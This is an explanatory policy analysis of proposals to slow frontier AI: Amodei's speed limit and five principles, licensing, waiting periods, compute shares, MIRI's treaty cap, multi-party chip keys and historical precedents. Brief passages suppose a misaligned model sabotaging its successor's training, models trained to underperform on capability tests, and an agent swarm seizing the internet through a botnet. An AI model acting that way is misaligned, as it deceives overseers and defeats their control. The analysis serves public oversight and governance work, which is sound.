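Amodei's September plan includes a possible agreement with China on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The reasoning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, is that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and everyone could be much safer, just as missile caps limited destruction while leaving both sides able to deter an attack.

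The comparison with nuclear arms control assumes that a small lead matters little. Once each superpower had enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack, a few hundred more made little difference, so both could accept rough equality. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to accept it.

Measurement is another difficulty. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites count missiles. That objection still stands, because METR's estimate from inside Anthropic was too rough to enforce a limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure even where the frontier is, although he prefers "pacing" to a "pause".

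SALT's negotiators wanted to limit destructive power, but they capped launchers because satellites could see launchers. The number of warheads grew within that cap until later treaties let inspectors count them. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a cap on the number of chips a developer may use for research, and developers would respond by getting more out of each chip. Such a cap might still be worth having, as SALT was, but it would limit an input. SALT offers no precedent for limiting how fast a technology improves, and missile technology kept improving throughout.

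Amodei has since moved towards something easier to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing speed limits into American law, in the form of a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. An inspector would still have to confirm that nobody at the company had used the model for research during the wait, and neither a satellite nor an inventory of chips could establish that.

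## Licences, waiting periods and the power to stop a run

A legally required waiting period is a form of permission, and it gives outsiders more power than any inspection. Embedded evaluators can only warn that a training run looks dangerous, but an outsider whose permission is required can act on that warning even when the developer disagrees.

A permission system still depends on verification, because a regulator can't tell whether a developer obeyed a refusal without knowing whether the run has started. The system also needs a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with frontier models.

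### Five forms of permission

| Form | When the overseer decides | What happens if the overseer does nothing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Before the run | The run doesn't start | A model that turns out more capable than anyone forecast |
| Checkpoint review | During the run | The run waits | Abilities that appear only in later training |
| Waiting period | After the run | The developer may use the model once the wait ends | Harm the model does during training |
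| Fixed cap | Years earlier, for all runs | Runs above the cap stay illegal | Dangerous models trained with less compute |
| Emergency stop | At any time | The run continues | Problems nobody notices |

Under a licensing law, a slow or understaffed overseer holds up every training run that needs its approval. An emergency stop power lets runs proceed unless the overseer intervenes, so developers would much prefer it. An agency that expects to be short of staff should probably want licensing, because companies would then have a reason to lobby for the agency to get a bigger budget.

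Before training starts, a licensing agency can examine a developer's security, its monitoring and the record of its previous model, but not the new model, which doesn't exist yet. Checkpoint reviews let the agency examine the new model during training, but they take time. Suppose a 30-day run has ten reviews, one every three days, and each takes a week. If training stops for every review, the run takes 100 days. If training continues, each verdict applies to a version of the model that is a week old. A few reviews, placed where the developer expects new abilities, seem more practical than a regular schedule.

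Stopping a run destroys very little work, because the developer can restart from its last checkpoint. But that checkpoint is a partly trained model, possibly a very capable one. A stop order that covered only training would still let the developer use the checkpoint internally, so the order has to cover its use as well.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has made the most detailed offer from any developer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI was moving far too fast for political institutions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, in a regulatory framework published with the essay and based on aircraft inspection.

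In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident suggested a similar but more capable swarm of agents might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own and researchers would have had little to study with the extra time.

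The plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who assess its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
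3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Besides chip controls, Amodei wanted any arrangement with China to come with stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes the essay's advice that companies should set voluntary standards until laws can be passed, since legislation takes time. The first of the three steps is verification, and the second amounts to a system of permission only if somebody can enforce the limits against a company that wants to exceed them.

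In October a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill leaked to Politico. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The advocates had a point, because an official would have to show that a model could cause harm on that scale before it had caused any, while the company held most of the evidence.

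### The five principles of 30 November

In the second essay, Amodei asks for a law covering only frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
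2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model may not help to improve the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
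5. **Pacing.** Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

A federal law of this kind would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits.

The second and fifth principles require full permission, and they apply to training itself. The first is weaker than it sounds. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate safety policy. Someone has to decide whether a report is good enough and what happens if it isn't.

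The fifth principle is Amodei's alternative to a compute cap. A cap treats careful and careless developers alike, while a capability condition gives developers a reason to build good safeguards, because they can continue once those safeguards are good enough. Nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, so the condition has to rely on checkpoint reviews or forecasts from smaller models. The essay proposes no figures for the levels and leaves them to a qualified agency. Until someone sets them, the principle could mean anything from a near-ban to no change from current practice.

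### How much a waiting period slows things down

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). It gives people time to study the new model before it starts shaping its successor.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models appear. Suppose a developer finishes one every 90 days. A 14-day wait would leave each model 76 days to work on its successor, and a 60-day wait would leave 30. A 90-day wait would leave none. If automation shortened the cycle to 20 days, even the 14-day wait would use up most of it. A short fixed wait therefore has little effect at today's pace and much more if progress accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow it down.

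Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for its own models as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this inadequate almost beyond words. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models and human researchers continue working during each wait.

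A company could also avoid the legal wait by improving in small steps. If the wait applied only to models that scored at least 10% above their predecessor on some index, eight steps of 9% each would almost double the score without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

Anthropic has also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and may delay it further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continue. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in the essay because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few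 months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The blog accepts that the date moved, because Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. METR's team inside the company could presumably check the start date against computing records. Separating safety research from capability research is harder, because a better method for training an honest model may well produce a more capable one, and an outside evaluator would also have trouble classifying it.

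### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026 AI Futures Project published four ways for the US government to slow frontier AI development. The group would start with the simplest and move to better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

During a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors could enforce this fairly easily, since any frontier training would break the rule. A company might stockpile training data to use after the pause, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready.

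**Compute shares.** The split described earlier allots 70% of compute to outside customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to improving capabilities. The obvious way to evade it is to disguise research as customer service. An outside firm could rent the model, generate training data with it and sell the data back to the developer. AI Futures Project therefore proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and having auditors confirm that the customers are real.

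Requiring companies to publish the research they do with the safety share discourages them from using it for capability research. They would pay for all of that research and give the results to their competitors. Some safety work needs secret production code, though, so researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold parts of their work. AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising it once the rules work.

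Five per cent is still a lot of computing. OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 85,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days at 40% utilisation. A developer that doubled its fleet would also double its research compute under the same rule. For this reason AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Companies might then train models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

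**A nine-month delay** would limit AI research to models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, its research tools would always be three generations behind. The public would get new models before the company's own researchers did, and a misaligned model would have to wait much longer for a chance to sabotage its successor's training. AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt self-improvement will be fast can easily accept the rule, because on their view it would change little.

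Auditors would have to inspect an AI system's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, and companies would have an incentive to call it something else. A model's age is also hard to define. A developer could keep adding reinforcement learning to an old model and claim the original date. If every update restarted the clock instead, a model like Cursor's, which changes every few hours, would never become old enough.

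**A risk ceiling** would limit the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. Several outside assessors would estimate that chance, and the government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below the limit. AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example, and admits that this is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that American aviation rules allow.

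With n companies each running a monthly risk r for t months, and the risks independent, the total is

1 − (1 − r)^(n × t)

If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42%. The total in AI Futures Project's illustration is roughly 40%, down from 75% at full speed. But 18 months is its figure for how long the dangerous stage would last at full speed, and the ceiling is supposed to slow companies down. If the stage lasted 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, and holding the total to 40% would require a ceiling of roughly 0.57%. Because the total depends on how long the stage lasts, a monthly ceiling needs to be paired with a limit on total risk.

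AI Futures Project considers this the best of the four if the government carries it out well, because it rewards a company for choosing a safer design as well as for slowing down. It is also the easiest to corrupt. Suppose five assessors each estimate 1.2%, so the company fails. If the company persuades one of them to say 0.1%, the average drops to 0.98% and it passes. Using the median would keep the result at 1.2%, which helps against one compliant assessor but not against a company that has won over three, or against all five being honestly wrong.

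### Stricter proposals

All these plans would allow frontier training to continue, at least after a pause. Scher and colleagues' treaty draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would stop it. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. People could continue using today's AI, but the coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Both bans would last until development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

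The 85,000 chips that OpenAI could keep for research under the compute-share rule would reach MIRI's limit in a little over eight hours. The two proposals differ because AI Futures Project wants companies to study increasingly capable models carefully, while MIRI's researchers expect that going much further at all could kill everyone. Officials would need far less judgment to apply MIRI's limit, since they would only have to count operations. MIRI's draft acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it and that better training methods could undermine it.

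Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill in Congress that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and considers slowing down insufficient. Somebody would still have to decide which training runs might produce a banned model. A judge could rule on a finished system, but by then the danger the sponsors fear would already exist. To work in time, the ban would need a measurable limit well below superintelligence, which would make it more like MIRI's cap.

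### Who would decide

A government agency can compel companies to comply, but it may lack people who understand the models. On 10 November, Australia's government announced a new regulator for frontier AI, with significant penalties for breaking the rules. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents. The announced duties don't include getting permission to train, and the government hasn't yet said which companies the duties cover.

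Licensed private testers can pay higher salaries and hire faster. But like embedded evaluators, they would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, unless the licensing agency assigned them and collected the fees itself.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body to test frontier models, patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, as The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* explains. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would work under federal oversight and test for national security risks with government laboratories,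 according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

A test 30 days before release comes after most of the training, so it can keep a model off the market but can't prevent a company from training it or using it internally. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports that Hassabis also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. That role would bring the body closer to overseeing training.

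Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body of this kind without the federal oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, after opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia stalled a public-private version.

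The planned authority would support testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its working group had not decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

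FINRA is therefore a poor comparison. American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, a federally supervised body that can fine them or expel them from the business. A company that could leave the AI authority at will and lose nothing would not need its permission for anything.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they could block | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
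| Amodei's five principles | Government agency, with licensed testers | Training, internal use and release | Outline for a law |
| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | Government, using several outside assessors | Operations above the ceiling | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Release in the United States | Proposal |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's own body | Not settled | Planned |
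| MIRI treaty draft | Coalition led by the United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Draft |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Congress | "Superintelligent" AI | Bill |

### Whether the leaders would write the rules for themselves

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry gets its regulator to serve it instead of the public. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House Accord of September is an example. The Accord asks companies for internal monitoring, a verification team, an external auditor and a board committee, most of which the largest developers already have. It also says it may make sense to turn these measures into law. Smaller competitors would then have to set them up from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has likewise called the companies' safety campaign a moat, or barrier against competitors.

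Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would be about 0.13% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX, but a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $100 million. Hassabis and Amodei answer that their rules would exempt companies below the frontier. But the exemption would not help a startup that is about to catch up with the leaders and so become a threat to them.

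The objection applies much less to a waiting period or a capability condition, because both slow down whoever has the most capable model. A company three months behind could continue while the leader waited. That seems unlikely to protect the leader, unless the agency set its thresholds so that followers had to wait for approval at the same level. Testing requirements and certified auditors, the planned authority's main business, are much better suited to keeping competitors out.

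Capture can also leave a regulator too weak to stop its sponsors. Anthropic's October draft is better evidence of this danger than the Accord is of the other danger, because the draft's minimum of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties would have protected Anthropic's own models from a refusal. The draft drew a backlash only because it leaked.

### Political misuse

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An administration could use a stop power to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised it, or let a run continue in return for a favour. It might never need to issue an order, because a company waiting for approval would already have a reason to be agreeable.

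American officials have some of this power without a licensing law. According to ITPro, the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing security concerns. A licensing law might even restrain the government if it replaced improvised orders with published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Amodei asks for clear procedures when regulators block a model.

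Some of these rules would be much easier for an official to abuse than others. AI Futures Project prefers numerical limits for this reason, because a compute share applies equally to every frontier company and an auditor who ignores a violation leaves evidence. Bias in an estimate of existential risk, by contrast, is nearly impossible to prove. The same reasoning favours MIRI's cap over Amodei's "unacceptable risk" standard, though the cap is much cruder.

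Emergency stops are the hardest to protect against abuse, since officials have to act before anyone can hold a hearing. A law could make each order lapse after, say, two weeks unless an independent panel renewed it. That would give an honest regulator time to present its evidence and limit the damage a vindictive one could do, though losing two weeks would still matter to a company with a lead of a few months.

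Appeals don't prevent favouritism. If an official quietly waives a 90-day wait for one developer, that developer won't complain, and its competitors may not know. Regulators would have to publish approvals and waivers as well as refusals, with enough of the reasoning for competitors to see whether they were treated the same way.

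## Joint control of training runs and its precedents

Under joint control, several parties must act together before a training run can start or continue. This differs from ordinary regulation, where a regulator can quietly waive a rule for a favoured developer because one agency makes the decision. At least one of the parties must be independent of the developer. If three executives of the same company each hold a key, the company has a sensible internal safeguard, but no outsider has any control over the run.

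People use "joint control" for three different arrangements. With shared keys, each developer keeps its own cluster, staff and models, but a training run needs several approvals. In a shared project, developers pool their compute and train models together. Under shared ownership, an outside body owns the compute and developers use it on that body's terms. A developer that falls out with its partners keeps its chips and researchers under a shared-key scheme, but may lose both if it leaves a shared project.

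### How three of five parties could approve a run

Suppose a training run needs approval from any three of five parties, which are the developer, a rival, a regulator, a foreign agency and an independent laboratory. Each party keeps a private key secret, and the chips store the matching public key. A party approves a request by signing it with its private key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine, but cannot use that key to forge one.

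1. The developer writes a request containing hashes of the training program, the data and the starting weights, along with a maximum number of FLOP and an expiry date.
2. Each party examines whatever evidence it is entitled to see, and signs or refuses.
3. A FlexHEG processor beside each chip looks for valid signatures from three different parties, then unlocks the chip for that program only.
4. The processor counts operations and watches the clock. When the permission runs out, the chip stops until three parties sign again.

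If permissions last a day, the parties can stop a run by not renewing them. When a run needs approval from m of n parties, any n − m + 1 of them can block it. For example, if three of five parties must approve a run, any three can block it.

An older technique, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits one key into five pieces, any three of which can rebuild it. It works because three points determine a parabola. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the curve. Two points reveal nothing about the key. But once three parties have rebuilt the key, whoever holds it can use it again without them. Separate signatures avoid this and also leave a record of who approved what.

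A memo on FlexHEG chips, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests using expiring licences to enforce rules that several governments have agreed. The chips could also encrypt a model's weights so that they work only on approved devices, which would prevent a developer from finishing a stopped run elsewhere. According to the memo, a concerted effort could demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, however, Ansari found no prototype of multi-party approval, and no settled answer on who should sign, how signers should protect their keys, or what should happen if one does not respond.

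Cluster software could serve a similar purpose much sooner. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, could reject any large job that lacked three signatures. But whoever administers the cluster can replace the scheduler. A software lock would therefore guard against mistakes and rogue employees, but would do little to restrain a company that didn't want to keep its promise, unless an outside party such as a cloud provider ran the scheduler.

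The list of keyholders is a less obvious weak point in both versions. If two parties could sign an update that changed the list, they could take control of a system meant to require three signatures. Changing the rules should require at least as many signatures as starting a run.

How many approvals to require depends on whether it is worse to approve a dangerous run or to refuse a safe one. Suppose each of five parties independently has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous run and a 10% chance of refusing a safe one.

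| Approvals needed | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead | Chance that the parties block a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Unanimity looks safest, but a system that blocks two good runs in five would probably not keep its members for long.

### Rivals, holdouts and threats

Suppose two rival laboratories, A and B, each hold a key, and any large training run at either laboratory requires both keys. If A refuses B's run, B can refuse A's next one, so each has a reason to be fair. But this incentive can fail if B asks to start a run just after A has finished one. A can refuse in order to keep its new lead, and B can't retaliate until A wants to train again, perhaps months later. If a neutral party held a third key and any two keys were enough, B could go ahead with the neutral party's approval instead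 of A's.

Collusion is harder to fix. If a third company overtakes laboratories A and B, each has a strong reason to sign whatever the other asks for, however risky. Keys held by rivals protect them from each other but do very little to protect anyone else, so the neutral party would need to hold a key without which the laboratories couldn't proceed.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies came close to an agreement to test each other's systems. This would be much milder than joint control of training runs, because the tests would show each company the other's weaknesses without letting it block the other's training.

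One party might withhold approval to get something in return. If each day of delay costs the developer $20 million and all five parties must agree, any one of them can demand almost that much per day for its signature. If three approvals are enough, a lone holdout can't demand anything, because the developer can ask the others. A government might want chips or a concession in an unrelated trade dispute instead of money. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Poland's parliament let a single deputy end a session, and foreign governments found that bribing one was a cheap way to paralyse the country.

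A keyholder who withholds approval has less bargaining power if the refusal does less damage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how authorities could sign some workloads as safe in advance, such as serving a specific model with its safeguards in place. Chips would then always run those workloads without a further licence. A holdout could still delay the next model, but could not cut off customers using one already approved. The drawback is that the keyholders could not withdraw this approval, even if someone later found a way around the model's safeguards.

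There also needs to be a rule for when a keyholder doesn't respond. It seems safer to treat silence as refusal and let a deputy sign after a few days. If silence counted as approval, someone could get a run approved by disabling a keyholder's email. The deputy keeps an official who is on holiday from blocking a run simply by being away.

Coercion is the hardest case. Under the three-of-five rule, one coerced keyholder can neither start a run nor stop one, which is the scheme's main attraction. But the table's figures are calculated on the assumption that keyholders fail independently. If three of them are in the same country, its government could coerce all three with a single order. If the chance of such an order is 10%, the chance of an improper run rises from 0.9% to at least 10%.

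Requiring four approvals and giving two of the keys to foreign parties would close this gap, because those two could together block whatever the government had forced on the other three. They could also block a training run that had nothing wrong with it, to help their own country's developers. Protection against one government therefore requires giving some power to another, which may be the least acceptable part of the idea for a company in the United States or China.

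### CERN and the consortium

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund and govern together, each with one vote on its council. Some people who want a "CERN for AI" mean a laboratory that would work alongside existing developers, and others mean one that would replace them.

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative to build an additional AI laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of governments will own the nonprofit laboratory, which will choose its own projects and divide computing time among them. Industrial partners have committed €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier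 research lab* reports that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

The governments are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. If those were H100s at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Even if the laboratory used all of that on one model, it would be less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. The initiative is an example of shared ownership, but it neither gives nor is intended to give anyone a say over training runs at OpenAI or Google.

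*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single laboratory for developing advanced AI, with a moratorium on that work everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The laboratory would concentrate on systems that are safe by design, and its member countries would share the benefits. The argument for a monopoly is that auditing a model after it is built is too late. That is a good reason to oversee training, but it doesn't establish that one organisation should do all of it, since a licensing agency or a set of shared keys would also take effect before the model existed.

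Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival countries could build up a joint laboratory step by step, each raising its investment as the others did. The more compute a country puts in, the less it could have left over for a secret project of similar size. A country worried about safety or security could hold back its next contribution. The scheme works only if the other countries know roughly how much compute each one started with. If a country has 5 million H100-equivalents and contributes 3 million, at most 2 million remain. But estimates of China's total could be wrong by a factor of ten, so other countries could not work out how much it had left.

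Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that such a laboratory could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that nobody agrees on how to govern it. CERN is an easier precedent because its members have little reason to defect. Its convention rules out military work, it publishes its results, and a country that secretly built a second particle collider would gain nothing over its neighbours.

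A single project run by one national government would not be joint control, however well it was managed, because one party could start and stop every training run. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the United States brought AGI development under its direct control, and recommends seven safety features based on interviews with experts. It warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving development to private companies would.

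### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, which would come close to making it a shared project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

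OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is ahead, and to assist it instead, has never given outsiders much basis for holding the company to it. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is ahead, and if three companies are about level, arguably none of them is ahead. The promise also doesn't provide for joint control of training runs. A rival that received OpenAI's chips and staff could still start and stop its own runs as before, and would have one fewer competitor.

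OpenAI still had the charter, including the clause, on its website in mid-August 2026. But it published five new principles in April, and Webtekno's *OpenAI Yeni İlkelerini Açıkladı* points out that they contain no comparable promise to step aside. The closest passage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιεύει νέο πλαίσιο αρχών για την AGI* (2026), accepts that OpenAI may at times need to cooperate with governments, international organisations and other AGI projects. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says the new principles guide its work. The company has apparently never withdrawn the old promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

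### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the AI race might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) notes that the account, published on 19 October, came from two people with knowledge of the meeting and does not describe official company strategy.

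Altman reportedly prefers an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Developers would continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety conditions once their models reached certain capabilities. Inc. Russia adds that the agency would track computing power and energy use and would depend on the cooperation of countries such as China. The agency would verify compliance and would have some power to grant or refuse permission if it could enforce its conditions, but developers would not share control of their training runs.

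Altman used the name "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, for a shared project in which the main laboratories would merge or work under one organisation that supplied models to its member countries. About a decade ago, Hassabis was talking about an AI organisation similar to CERN.

The "Eliezer plan" is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. In it, one developer builds AI that improves itself, and the developer becomes overwhelmingly rich and deprives everyone else of chips, or "melts" them, as Altman put it. The developer could then stop any training run in the world, with no outside control over its own. Altman called this terrible and reportedly mentioned it only for completeness.

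OpenAI's leaders want to decide within a year which path to support. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that Altman also told staff the company must not lose ground to its competitors. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI might want to be strong when negotiations begin. But if every leading developer reasons the same way, the race continues until one of them wins.

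### Three precedents

Governments have tried before to put dangerous or strategic industries under common control. The results depended a good deal on what each member already had.

| Arrangement | Who could start? | Who could stop? | Why members accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| International atomic authority (proposed in 1946) | The authority, for any plant that could make bomb material | The authority | The Soviet Union did not |
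| Thor missiles in Britain (1959–1963) | Britain and the United States together | Either government | Each lacked something the other had |
| European Coal and Steel Community (1952–2002) | Each firm | The common authority, usually with governments' consent | Trade, security, and for West Germany a return to equal standing |

**The atomic authority.** In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, published a plan to keep countries from building atomic bombs. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, had drafted it. They included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium supplies and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors, and would need a licence from the authority to do so.

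The consultants had considered inspecting plants owned by individual countries, but decided it would fail. Few good scientists would want careers as inspectors, while an authority that built reactors would employ people who knew what to look for. Common ownership would also make cheating obvious, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's hands would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for. Similarly, if only an international body could own large computing clusters, any other large cluster would be illegal regardless of what it was training, though inspectors would still have to find it.

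The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that other governments could seize the plants on theirs. Chips might be safer than reactors in this respect, because a captured cluster would stop working when its permissions expired, provided the locks held, while a captured reactor would keep producing plutonium.

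Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added penalties for violators that no country could veto. The United States and its allies had a comfortable majority there, so Soviet leaders could expect their rivals to judge and punish them. They also objected that the United States would keep making bombs until the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and to work out controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll.

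The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and might well have rejected any version. Even so, the United States was asking other countries to abandon their chance of catching up before it gave up its own lead. A leading AI developer would be asking the same of its rivals if it offered to put future training runs under joint control but kept exclusive use of its best existing models.

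The United States stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England. British crews operated them, but the warheads remained in American custody. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so both governments had to agree to a nuclear strike using them.

Both governments had good reasons to agree. The United States needed bases abroad because Thor, with a range of about 2,400 kilometres, couldn't reach Moscow from American soil, and American law did not allow the government to give warheads away. Britain got missiles it hadn't had to develop and a chance to repair relations with Washington after the Suez crisis of 1956.

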